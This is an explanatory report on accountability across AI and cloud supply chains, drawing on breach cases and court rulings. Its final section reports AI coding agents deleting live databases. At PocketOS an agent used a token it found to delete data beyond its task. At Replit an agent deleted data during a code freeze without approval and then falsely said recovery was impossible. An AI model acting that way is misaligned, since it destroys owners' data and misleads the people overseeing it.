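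Another engineer, who built demonstrations of machine translation from an open-source framework, did not accept full responsibility for the framework because others had written it. The engineer expected whoever used the demonstrations to know about bias in translation, and thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. A technical lead at a company that made virtual reality software for defence customers was glad to have program managers as a "buffer" against users.

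Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes with modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that each developer can ignore the details of the others. Modularity is usually good engineering, but the same habit can lead developers to ignore the people the finished product affects. The interviews can't show how often this leads to harm, and the researchers found some participants through existing contacts and referrals. They do show that engineers can pass responsibility along sincerely. Widder and Nafus thought the translation engineer was stating what seemed a plain fact, not trying to escape blame.

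Other critics see the problem as more deliberate. Cobbe and colleagues argue that providers arrange supply chains to keep control and commercial advantage while reducing their legal risk and accountability. On this view, companies that complain about the difficulty of assigning responsibility have helped to create it. Nissenbaum's barrier of ownership without liability supports this view, since companies choose to write broad disclaimers and refuse audits. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the clerk and the engineer would still fail to stop the refunds without any disclaimers.

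Researchers disagree about how much of this problem can be fixed. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that accountability for AI cannot be achieved under nine categories of conditions, including shared responsibility across companies and the inability to trace causes through a system. Cooper and colleagues are more hopeful, and regard tracing harm through models that other people trained as a technical challenge that researchers can address. Both may be right about different cases, because better tracing methods can't help when the records of a decision no longer exist.

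*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) attributes much of the difficulty to poor records. Without common standards for record-keeping, it is hard to find where an AI supply chain failed or who could repair the damage, and each company can plausibly blame another. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers still have relatively little evidence about which organisations depend on which.

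Regulators can sometimes penalize one company in a chain without first deciding how much blame every other contributor deserves. For example, *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* mentions that the US communications regulator fined Lingo Telecom $1 million for transmitting robocalls that used AI to imitate President Biden's voice.

### Responsibility for the design of oversight

These replies weaken some premises of the original argument more than others. Having many contributors does not by itself excuse anyone, and a developer's inability to predict an exact failure is a weak excuse once that kind of failure is familiar. But the person who knows about a problem may still not be the one with the power to stop it, and companies may have no common forum in which to demand explanations.

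In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) proposes that organisations name particular people to monitor how responsibility is arranged and to correct or report any defects. If these overseers neglect the job, it is clear whom to blame, even when many people contributed to the eventual disaster. Thompson admits the irony of treating a problem of many hands by adding more hands, but the added overseers have a precisely defined duty.

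At the retailer, an overseer's job would be to make sure that the clerk knew whom to call, that somebody checked more than the monthly total, and that the retailer kept its records until the finance department had reviewed them. The overseer would not have to read every refund, but could be blameworthy for the gap between the clerk and the engineer even if neither of them was.

Thompson's closest case to a divided runtime is the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. BP, Halliburton and Transocean all contributed to the disaster, and the workers on the rig did not know who was in charge when it exploded. Several government agencies shared responsibility for oversight, and none had overall authority. The main agency had to both regulate and promote drilling, and the government later split it into three parts to separate these conflicting tasks.

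Thompson wants overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, and these requirements often conflict. The engineer who built the refund agent knows it best but would be checking their own work. An outside auditor would be more independent but might not think to look in the agent's memory for an old favour. Model providers have a financial conflict similar to that of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 crisis, which banks paid to rate the securities they wanted to sell. A provider that suspends a customer's agent loses the income from its calls. (It may still do so to protect its reputation.)

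Overseers also need investigations that establish who decided what. Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for avoiding the question of individual responsibility and blaming a "failure of imagination", since nobody could tell from that finding which job to redesign. An incident report that says only that the refund agent malfunctioned would be just as unhelpful. The report should say that one person could delete the 90-day limit without anyone else's approval, though it need not shame the engineer by name.

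Governments can impose such changes on an industry. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching resource from the University of Texas, describes how the US Food and Drug Administration restructured its reporting requirements for radiation equipment after accidents with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine. The retailer has no comparable authority over its suppliers. It can appoint an overseer for its own staff, but without a contract or a law, that person cannot make the model provider keep its logs for longer or make the payment company check the date of an order.

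## Who had to answer when cloud customers lost data?

Firms that rent computing from a cloud provider have faced a similar difficulty for years. A bank that uses Amazon's cloud chooses its own settings but cannot send an overseer into Amazon's data centres. Cloud providers deal with this by publishing a *shared responsibility model*, which divides security tasks between the provider and its customers. In Amazon's version, Amazon is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning its buildings, its hardware and the software behind its services. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, which includes its data and the settings that control who can reach it.

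The division of responsibility between provider and customer depends on the service. A customer that rents a bare server has to patch the server's operating system, while a customer that rents a finished application does not.

| Task | Rented server | Managed storage | Finished application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the buildings and hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Patch the operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
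| Secure the application | Customer | Customer | Provider |
| Decide who may log in | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Decide what data to store | Customer | Customer | Customer |

AWS calls some tasks shared, meaning that each side does its own version of them. For example, AWS patches its systems and the customer patches its own. Neither has to check the other's work. The people whose data the customer stores never agreed to this division, and they can sue both companies if someone steals their data.

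Courts have heard several such lawsuits, but the results are weaker evidence than headlines suggest. In the United States, a company can try to end a lawsuit early by filing a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks only whether the law would give them a remedy, so a claim that survives is plausible but unproven. All the rulings below are on such motions, and none of the settlements assigns fault.

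### Capital One's firewall

In March 2019 an intruder copied personal data that Capital One, an American bank, kept in storage rented from AWS. The theft affected 106 million people, according to Fortune's *Capital One is fined $80 million for huge data breach* (2020).

The bank ran a firewall on a rented server, and a mistake in the firewall's settings let an outsider pass commands through it. The outsider used the firewall to request the server's temporary credentials from an internal AWS service, which supplies them so that programs can reach other services without a stored password. The credentials were valid and the bank had given them access to its storage, so AWS's storage service returned the files.

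The bank had logs that its staff could later use to trace the intrusion, but it learned of the theft only in July, when a stranger emailed to say that some of its data seemed to be on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

Under the shared responsibility model, the bank was responsible for configuring the firewall and setting the credentials' access rights. AWS's responsibility is harder to judge. Its credential service answered requests from the server without checking whether an outsider had prompted them, a weakness security researchers already knew about. That October, US senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Amazon over this weakness. In November AWS released a version of the service that blocks many such attacks, but customers had to opt in.

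The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), fined the bank $80 million in August 2020. According to the OCC's *Consent Order* (2020), the bank failed in about 2015 to set up effective risk assessment before moving its operations to the cloud. The OCC also found poor network controls, inadequate protection against data loss and a failure to deal effectively with alerts. Its findings mention neither the theft nor Amazon.

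The regulator also criticised the bank's internal auditors for missing numerous weaknesses and not reporting effectively to the board's audit committee on those they found. It said that when the auditors did raise certain concerns, the board failed to take effective action to hold management accountable. The bank neither admitted nor denied any of this.

These findings come close to what Thompson asked of an investigation. They identify the jobs that people did badly, although they name no individual at fault. The directors signed the order as a board, and the OCC kept the right to act against people connected with the bank. The firewall matters little to the findings, because even if the bank had corrected that one setting in time, it would still have had auditors who missed weaknesses and alerts that nobody handled properly.

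The OCC also issued a cease and desist order against the bank, according to *OCC Imposes $80 Million Penalty in Connection With Bank Data Breach* (2020), by the American law firm Cleary Gottlieb. The bank had to form a compliance committee and send the government a progress report every quarter, as American Banker reported in *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*. The OCC eventually decided that the bank no longer needed the extra supervision. The regulator was a forum in Bovens's sense, because the bank had to answer to it. Few companies that deploy agents answer to such a forum.

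Cleary Gottlieb called the $80 million penalty the first significant one against a bank over a data breach or the OCC's security guidelines. The absence of a penalty for Amazon does not clear the company, because the OCC based the penalty on its authority over the two Capital One banks and did not set out to divide the blame between them and their supplier.

### The claims against Amazon

Capital One's customers tried to divide responsibility for the breach between the bank and Amazon. In one complaint, *Edmondson et al v. Capital One Financial Corporation et al*, the plaintiffs alleged that all the defendants had known of the vulnerabilities behind the breach and had still failed to protect the data. If they could prove that, Amazon would find it harder to argue that the firewall was the bank's responsibility alone.

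Capital One and Amazon both asked the federal court in Virginia to dismiss the case, but on 18 September 2020 the judge rejected most of their arguments (Bloomberg Law, *Amazon Can’t Avoid Consumer Claims From Capital One Cloud Hack*, 2020). Claims of negligence, breach of contract and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit) went ahead against the two companies "in part or in full" under the laws of six states, according to Mealey's (2020). The number of states matters because negligence is mostly state law in the US, and states differ on when one party owes another a duty of care.

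Amazon was only indirectly connected to the people whose data the intruder took. They had applied to a bank for a credit card, and the bank had chosen AWS. The ruling therefore shows that the lack of a contract with the people affected does not always protect a supplier at this early stage of a case.

By June 2021 the parties were arguing about summary judgment, in which a judge considers whether the evidence leaves anything for a trial to decide. The plaintiffs argued that Amazon had a duty to take reasonable care because it should have secured its networks and known about threats to Capital One's data, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs argue Amazon, Capital One can't escape data breach case* (2021). They also objected that Capital One was relying on inadmissible hearsay from the criminal case against the hacker.

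The case ended in a $190 million settlement in which both companies denied liability. That is less than $2, before legal fees, for each of the roughly 100 million Americans affected. No jury decided whether a cloud provider owes a duty of care to its customers' customers, so the case also leaves open whether a model provider does.

### Snowflake's optional safeguard

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies. In 2024 criminals stole data belonging to at least 165 of its customers. Snowflake and the security firms that investigated found no evidence of a flaw in its platform. The criminals had logged in with the customers' own usernames and passwords. Malware had collected many of these from employees' and contractors' computers. Some of the passwords were years old and still worked.

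Snowflake's customers could have turned on multi-factor authentication for the accounts, but they had not. It requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. In a shared responsibility model, customers are responsible for logins, so Snowflake could say that it had done its part.

But Snowflake had chosen to make the check optional. It did not let customers' administrators require it of all their users until July 2024, after the thefts, and it made the check the default for new accounts from that October. (American courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later improvement to prove earlier carelessness, because that might discourage companies from making improvements.) Customers and Snowflake could each have prevented many of the thefts, and a written division of tasks doesn't settle whether a supplier should let its customers go without such a check.

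Snowflake and its customers could also see different warning signs. A customer could recognise that a login came from a country where it had no staff. Snowflake knew less about each customer's staff, but only Snowflake could see similar logins at dozens of customers at once.

People whose data the criminals took sued Snowflake and many of its customers. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Transfer Order* (2024) describes an early request to combine claims against Snowflake, AT&T, Advance Auto Parts, Cricket Wireless and Ticketmaster. By October 2024 the combined litigation in Montana included 108 cases, and the plaintiffs alleged that more than 500 million people had their information stolen, according to the US District Court for the District of Montana's *Order Regarding Initial Case Management Conference* (2024).

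Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025) reports that the plaintiffs told the court Snowflake's clients could have averted the breach by using multi-factor authentication, which Snowflake allegedly advertised. Snowflake remained in the case, even though this argument seems to help it. In late October 2025, Judge Brian Morris found that the consumers had standing to sue, which requires a sufficient injury of their own.

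Other rulings that week kept both levels in court:

- Negligence and other claims continued against Snowflake, Ticketmaster and the loan marketplace LendingTree. The judge also refused to send claims to private arbitration, as Grande (2025), in *Snowflake, Clients Can't Escape MDL Over Cloud Data Breach*, reported.
- Claims under consumer or privacy statutes in California, Montana and Massachusetts survived, according to MLex's *US data breach lawsuits against Snowflake, Ticketmaster move forward* (2025).
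- Parents and students from the Los Angeles school district could pursue negligence and consumer protection claims. Snowflake also largely failed to remove financial institutions from the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs* (2025).

The Los Angeles plaintiffs have the least say in security. A pupil does not choose the school district's database company and cannot check whether a district employee's login requires a code.

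According to Bloomberg Law's *Advance Auto, Neiman Marcus Settle Snowflake Data Breach Suits* (2025), two Snowflake customers agreed to pay settlements, Advance Auto Parts $10 million and the retailer Neiman Marcus $3.5 million, and the judge gave final approval that October. On 19 December, the court dismissed the Advance Auto plaintiffs' claims against Snowflake "with prejudice", so they cannot bring them again. Snowflake and the plaintiffs had jointly requested the dismissal, according to the US District Court for the District of Montana's *Order Granting Joint Motion to Dismiss Claims by Advance Auto Plaintiffs* (2025). The court dismissed the Neiman Marcus plaintiffs' claims against Snowflake on the same day.

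These payments do not establish that the customers were more at fault. Companies settle for many reasons, including the cost of lawyers, and the judge did not compare Advance Auto's conduct with Snowflake's. Other claims were still pending that month. In its *Order Denying Remand* (2025), the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation refused to send one plaintiff's case against AT&T and Snowflake back to New York.

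### MOVEit and its three levels

MOVEit is a file-transfer program made by Progress Software. Many firms ran it on their own servers, so Progress did not operate those copies. In May 2023 a criminal group called Clop began stealing files from these servers through a flaw that Progress had not yet found. Progress released a fix within days, but by then Clop had already stolen files from many of its customers.

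Some of those customers were handling other companies' data. The insurer Genworth, for example, used a firm called PBI to check whether policyholders had died, and PBI used MOVEit. A policyholder might have heard of Genworth but had little reason to know about PBI or Progress. The plaintiffs therefore sued Progress, which made MOVEit, the firms that ran the program (which the court called direct users), and those firms' clients.

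On 31 July 2025, a federal court in Massachusetts ruled on the motions to dismiss and held that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that Progress was "uniquely well-situated to prevent the harm". The quotation comes from Hagens Berman's *Court Responds to Defendants’ Requests to Dismiss Bellwether Complaint* (2025). Hagens Berman represents plaintiffs, so it had reason to pick passages that suited them.

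The court's remark about Progress relies on ability, which was a poor guide to duty in the case of the cheesecake and the plane ticket. But here only one company had the ability, because only Progress could repair MOVEit's code.

Even so, the court also found it plausible that the direct users had breached a duty to take reasonable measures to protect the data. A firm that runs a file server can limit how long files stay on it and watch for unusual downloads, even if it cannot read the program's code. The plaintiffs' allegations included a failure to turn on audit logging. A log could have exposed the theft sooner and shown whose files were taken, though it would not have fixed the flaw.

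The plaintiffs alleged that clients, who controlled neither the code nor the server, had failed to vet their vendors. This is the hardest of the three theories to connect to the harm. Vetting would not have revealed a flaw that Progress itself had not found. It might have revealed that a supplier kept old files for no reason or had switched off its logs, but the plaintiffs would still have to show that fixing this would have protected them.

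After the rulings, the case moved to discovery, in which both sides must hand over evidence. The allegations about logs and vetting will be easier to judge once the companies have produced their records.

Attackers linked to Clop had struck in a similar way in December 2020, when they exploited flaws in an ageing file-transfer product made by Accellion. Accellion released a fix that month, but the email tool it used to warn customers failed. The Reserve Bank of New Zealand received no warning until 6 January 2021, after thieves had taken its files. The bank's outside reviewers found no evidence that Accellion had told the bank about attacks on other customers, and thought this information would probably have changed the bank's decisions.

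The Reserve Bank had also made the damage worse by storing files in the product, which it had acquired for sending them. Another Accellion customer, the American supermarket chain Kroger, agreed to pay $5 million to settle claims over data stolen from it. An oversight duty that depends on a supplier's warning needs a backup in case the warning does not arrive, and a customer can at least check for new fixes itself.

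### What changes when the customer runs an agent

The OCC's findings against Capital One apply most directly to agents because they concern how a firm supervises itself. An official who examined the late refunds in the same way would ask whether the retailer had assessed the risks before launching the agent, who had to respond to alerts, and what the directors did when somebody raised a concern, and would spend little time on the engineer's deleted sentence. However, retailers have no equivalent of the OCC, and the financial industry has stricter rules than most about relying on suppliers.

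The dispute over Snowflake's logins could also recur with AI agents. Vendors of hosted agents offer approval gates, which pause the agent until a person approves an action, and many let the deploying firm decide whether to use them. If a firm leaves the gate off and its agent empties a customer's account, the vendor can say that the firm chose the setting, and the customer can ask why the vendor allowed it. The vendor's position is somewhat better than Snowflake's was, because typing a login code takes a few seconds, whereas approving every $40 refund would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent. A vendor might more reasonably require approval only above a certain amount.

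The reasoning about Progress also fits a model provider when one fault affects many firms at once. If an update makes a model check dates less carefully, every retailer that uses it may start paying refunds after the deadline. Only the provider can change the model, and it can do so without waiting for customers to install anything. But Progress could identify and remove a specific error in its code, while a provider that retrains a model to check dates more strictly may make it too strict about something else.

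The table of tasks works less well for agents than for storage. A storage service returns a file if the credentials allow it, so investigators at Capital One could find the wrong setting and say whose it was. With an agent, the retailer writes the 90-day limit and the provider's model interprets it, so a late refund may result from the two together. A table can assign the wording to one company and the model to the other and still not show which of them caused the refund. Several companies and industry groups have nonetheless drawn up shared responsibility frameworks for AI. The retailer can avoid much of the problem by putting the limit in ordinary code, where it would be clear who was responsible for a failure.

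Data breaches also give outsiders a reason to complain. Every US state requires companies to notify people after certain thefts of their data, and many of the people notified can sue. If a retailer's agent gives overly generous refunds, nobody has to disclose it. The retailer has lost its own money, so its dispute with the model provider would depend mainly on their contract. The breach cases are a better guide to an agent that emails a customer's address to a stranger, because that customer, like the pupils in Los Angeles, never agreed to the division of tasks.

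A thief is also usually easier to recognise than a mistaken agent. Once Capital One looked at its logs, it was clear that the intruder should not have had the files. The refund agent, however, is authorised to use the retailer's payment key, and some refunds for old orders may be deliberate exceptions, so someone who knows the retailer's rules has to decide which ones are wrong. The payment company is in much the same position as Snowflake was when the criminals logged in with valid passwords.

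## What happens when one party holds the logs or the access keys of another?

Capital One at least had logs of the theft from its storage. Few of the organisations whose email an intruder read in 2023 had a comparable record. Microsoft, which hosted their email, gave the most useful record of mailbox access only to customers with a premium licence.

### The log that exposed the intruder

In May and June 2023, a hacking group with suspected ties to the Chinese government broke into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations, and into 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These figures come from the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government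 and industry members.

The group had obtained a secret key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign tokens, the pieces of data that a service accepts as proof that someone has signed in. Microsoft's identity system signs each token it issues and the mail service checks the signature, so anyone with the key could forge tokens that the mail service would accept. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a flaw in Microsoft's software, it also worked for business and government accounts.

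Analysts at the State Department noticed odd activity on 15 June. The next day they saw several alerts from a rule they had written, known internally as Big Yellow Taxi. The rule used MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access. State's staff had worked out which applications normally opened its mailboxes and how each behaved, and the rule flagged anything different. It had raised false alarms before, and this activity could also have been innocent, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft that day. State told the FBI that the group had been in its mailboxes since 13 June, so the rule caught it within about three days.

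The State Department could write the rule only because it had bought Microsoft's G5 government licence, which included Purview Audit (Premium). Customers without that product could not get the log, and few if any of the other victims had it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA later re-enacted the email theft and concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in the log.

The Commerce Department did not have the licence for Microsoft's premium log. Microsoft told it about the intrusion on 23 June and at first dated the theft to 21 June, but records Microsoft supplied later showed that the group had got in on 6 June. Microsoft switched on the premium log for Commerce but could not hand over earlier entries because it had never collected them. The British victims had no premium log either, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre struggled to verify what Microsoft told it about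 earlier activity.

Commerce's security team may well have had a duty to watch the department's mailboxes, and its superiors could have demanded an explanation when it missed an intruder. But whoever chose the cheaper licence had already left the team unable to detect this one.

### What Microsoft missed

Microsoft learned of the intrusion from a customer, even though it could see far more than any customer could. It did not check incoming tokens against a record of those it had issued, a precaution Google uses as widely as it can. It also had no alert for signing keys that had grown too old. It had meant to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, but stopped replacing consumer keys altogether that year after a manual replacement led to a major outage. The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and found that other large cloud providers had controls that could have blocked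 or detected it.

For ten days after State's warning, Microsoft still assumed that the group had used stolen passwords or infected devices. It had no logs that could show how the group got the key. In September 2023 it published a post saying that a file saved when a system crashed had probably carried the key out of a secure network. It soon realised that it had found no such file containing the key, but it did not correct the post until March 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. Customers had no way to check the original explanation, and some may have concluded that Microsoft had found and closed the gap. Although the Board could only recommend changes, it could keep questioning Microsoft about the explanation.

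People with personal accounts depended on Microsoft even more. Some mistook its warnings for spam. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent, so he changed it without using the link. A month later, the FBI told him that someone had been reading his email.

### What a log costs now

Eight days after it disclosed the intrusion, Microsoft announced in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that it would give standard customers detailed logs of email access, and more than 30 other types of log data, at no extra cost. It also doubled the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. CISA had been working with the company on this for over a year, so the intrusion was probably not the only reason. The Review Board went further, recommending that providers across the industry log every access to a customer's business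 data, including access by their own staff, and let the customer read those logs free of charge for at least six months.

The current periods come from Microsoft's documentation:

| Audit log | Retention | What the customer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, entries before 17 October 2023 | 90 days | An ordinary business licence |
| Standard, later entries | 180 days | An ordinary business licence |
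| Premium | One year for email, files and identity records; 180 days for the rest unless the customer extends it | An E5 licence or an add-on for each user |
| Ten-year option | Ten years, for entries made after the customer sets it up | A further add-on for each user |

The price of the premium tier is hard to isolate because the E5 licence includes much besides logs. Redress Compliance's *License the audit trail, not every seat* estimates that an organisation with 10,000 users would pay about $2.39 million more a year, or $239 per user, to put everyone on E5 than to buy premium logging only for the people who need it. Redress Compliance advises companies on negotiating such contracts, so it has a reason to emphasise the saving, but a finance department might still refuse to buy E5 for everyone because of the extra cost.

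Six months is longer than the 30 days for which some model providers keep model calls, but it would not have covered the Microsoft case, in which the company advised customers to examine their logs from April 2021 to June 2023. By then, according to an analyst at Directions on Microsoft (2023), customers who had not been saving copies elsewhere could look back only to June 2023 on the cheaper E3 licence, or to September 2022 on E5.

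Microsoft's longer retention periods for log entries depend on the licence of the user whose action creates the entry. This could matter for AI agents that run with their creator's access rights. The record of the emails an agent opened could last a year if its creator has a premium licence, but would last 180 days for an identical agent built by a colleague without one.

A party cannot fulfil a duty to monitor without access to the logs, but having access does not ensure that anyone will read them. The Board heard that few organisations analysed MailItemsAccessed in detail even when they had it, and that smaller ones would find it difficult because the log is so large. State's analysts had spent three years dealing with suspicious mailbox access before they caught this case, and a small retailer has nobody with that experience. Giving the retailer the log free of charge would probably do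 more to weaken its excuse for missing an intruder than to help it find one.

### How a stolen token opened hundreds of databases

Two years later, thieves reached hundreds of companies' data with tokens that were genuine. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. Its maker, Salesloft, lets them connect it to other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records and support requests. The connection uses a standard called OAuth, which allows one program to act inside another without knowing anyone's password:

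1. An administrator at the company opens Drift's settings and asks to connect a Salesforce account.
2. Salesforce has the administrator log in and authorise the connection. If the company requires a code from a phone, the administrator enters it now.
3. Salesforce issues Drift an access token and a refresh token.
4. Drift sends the access token with each request, and Salesforce returns whatever data the authorisation covers.
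5. When the access token expires, Drift uses the refresh token to get a new one, and the administrator does not have to log in again.

A service usually accepts such a token from anyone who presents it. Konthalapally explains in *When OAuth Tokens Go Rogue* that thieves who hold the tokens bypass multi-factor authentication completely, because that check took place when the administrator logged in. Drift held tokens for many customers, so whoever stole them could read those customers' Salesforce records without breaking into the customers' own systems or finding a flaw in Salesforce.

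Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* gives the company's account of how this happened. From March to June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account and downloaded code. The intruder then entered Drift's AWS environment, took the tokens and used them from 8 to 18 August to copy customers' data. In early September, CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account or why the tokens were in the AWS environment. A closing summary of the investigation by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, added that the intruder had used Salesloft's own GitHub access tokens to search for secrets, but it did not explain where those access tokens had come from.

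Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations the theft might have affected. Its researchers thought the intruder's main aim was to find more credentials. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the intruder searched the stolen records for passwords, AWS keys and Snowflake tokens.

Cloudflare, which provides internet security and hosting services, published a timeline of its own case. The intruder entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days studying how it worked. On 17 August the intruder copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the evidence. Customers had sometimes pasted credentials into those cases, and Cloudflare (2025) found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text. It replaced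 them all and saw no sign of misuse.

### Who noticed and who revoked the tokens

Salesloft reported a problem on 20 August, two days after the last known theft from Salesforce accounts, and worked with Salesforce that day to revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens. Salesloft didn't disclose in its notice how the intruder was discovered. Cloudflare heard nothing from either company until 23 August, by which time the thief had held its data for six days. *Companies affected by the widespread Salesloft Drift OAuth token compromise*, a website that collects the victims' statements, records that the software company Workday also learned of the theft on 23 August. Workday immediately disconnected Drift.

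Salesloft initially believed that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were at risk. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the intruder had also stolen tokens for Drift's email product and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a few Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and disabled the connection. As in the Microsoft case, customers who relied on their supplier's first account would have misjudged their own risk.

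Salesloft could not cancel every credential Drift held. Some customers had connected Drift to other services by giving it an API key, a fixed password for programs, and had to revoke each key in the service that issued it. A firm that wants to be able to shut off an agent in an emergency therefore needs a list of the credentials the agent holds and who can cancel each one.

Salesforce took the broadest action. It disabled Drift's connection and then, on 28 August, disconnected every Salesloft product, according to its *Security Advisories*. It reconnected all of them except Drift on 7 September, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site about Salesforce. Salesloft's customers went ten days without those other connections, though Salesloft had said there was no evidence of malicious activity in them. During that time, Salesloft's AI agents kept working from the data they had last copied from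 Salesforce.

The companies described their own parts in this differently. Salesforce said the problem did not come from a vulnerability in its core platform, and Google said nobody had compromised Google Workspace. Both statements are consistent with what happened, since their services had carried out requests made with valid tokens. The security company Zscaler, whose customers' contact details were among the stolen data, told CyberScoop that it was waiting for findings from Salesloft and Salesforce "since this happened in their infrastructure". Cloudflare instead apologised to its customers and wrote, "We are responsible for the choice of tools we use."

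Cloudflare's answer, that it was responsible, is more useful to the people whose data it held because it gives them someone to question. But Cloudflare still could not see into Salesloft's GitHub account, where the trouble had begun months earlier. Giving Drift access meant that Cloudflare needed to detect another company's failures, and the only evidence it could reach was in the records of its own Salesforce account. Those records were good enough to reconstruct the theft afterwards, though nobody had noticed it at the time. Cloudflare says that logs of communication between outside services can be hard to capture.

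### What a customer could have done

At least one Drift customer stopped the thief without knowing that anything was wrong at Salesloft. Someone tried to use a stolen Drift token to access the Salesforce account of Okta, which sells login and identity software. The attempt failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept connections only from approved internet addresses, according to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025). Drift's genuine traffic came from a known set of addresses, so a request from anywhere else was suspicious even with a valid token.

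This took considerable work. Okta had to route its own employees through a private network so that they too would have approved addresses. It also says that many software suppliers do not offer the setting. As a further protection, Okta recommends tokens that work only for the program that requested them, and it has built support for them into products it sells. The Cyber Safety Review Board had recommended the same technique to cloud providers in March 2024, more than a year before the Drift thefts.

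Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that in late October 2025, thieves stole tokens from Gainsight, another application that companies connect to Salesforce, and used them in much the same way as the tokens stolen from Drift. Okta was also a Gainsight customer and again escaped harm.

A retailer whose vendor hosts its refund agent could take the same precaution as Okta by asking the payment company to accept its credential only from the vendor's IP addresses. That would stop a thief from using a copied credential elsewhere, but it would not stop the late refunds, because those requests come from the vendor's own servers.

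## What have incidents with AI agents shown?

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage bookings and payments. The agent used a token that it found in a file. PocketOS had created the token and left it there.

Four companies controlled parts of the runtime. Anthropic supplied the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and Cursor supplied the coding agent. PocketOS gave the agent its task and some rules, and Railway hosted the database.

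### A database deleted in nine seconds

Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the account of PocketOS's founder. The agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system when it encountered a credential mismatch. It looked for another credential, found the Railway token and deleted a storage volume to fix the mismatch. The volume held the live data. The deletion took nine seconds and seemed to remove the backups as well, so the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them.

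Crane blames Cursor and Railway. Cursor advertised guardrails that could stop an agent from damaging live systems, and Railway deleted the volume without asking anyone to confirm. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, and Crane says Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete data. Crane leaves the model's responsibility for another post. Crane's only comment on PocketOS's own role is that the company would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do.

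Abdelwahab, a Railway employee, gave the company's reply in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token was valid, so Railway's system carried out the request as it would have for any customer's script. Crane had written that Railway offered no way to limit a token's powers. Abdelwahab wrote that narrower tokens existed but that Railway had not made the choice obvious, and that PocketOS's token had the widest access possible.

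Railway's website would have allowed 48 hours to undo the deletion of the same volume, but a request sent directly by a program took effect without that delay. Railway has since added the delay for direct requests. It also recovered the data, though Crane had waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* treated Railway's post as an admission of some culpability. Neither Crane's account nor Railway's includes a reply from Cursor or Anthropic about the deletion.

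Crane presents the agent's explanation, which lists the rules it had broken, as a written confession. This is weak evidence, because a model writes such text after the event and the text may not match whatever produced the action. One of the rules the agent quoted also did not literally cover deleting a database, since it forbade destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code.

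The deletion took nine seconds, so nobody could have prevented the loss by watching the agent. Oversight had to come from choices the companies had made earlier. PocketOS could have kept the token somewhere else, Cursor could have paused the agent before it sent the request, and Anthropic could have trained the model to be more cautious. But if Railway had delayed the deletion, that would have worked whatever the agent's reason for it, and the same delay would have protected every customer at once. Railway already delayed deletions that people made through its website.

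### One vendor for everything

Nine months earlier, a customer of the software platform Replit had lost a database in a similar way, but with fewer companies involved. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with Replit's agent. The app and its database were also on Replit, according to a Fast Company article that *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* quotes.

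In July 2025 the agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that nobody could recover the data. Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered it by hand, while Fast Company credits Replit with the recovery.

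Lemkin complained publicly on 18 July. Two days later Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "Unacceptable and should never be possible", as NDTV reported. Masad promised a refund and an investigation, and said Replit had begun to separate test databases from live ones automatically. (Railway's chief executive told Crane much the same, that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible", although Railway's system had allowed it.)

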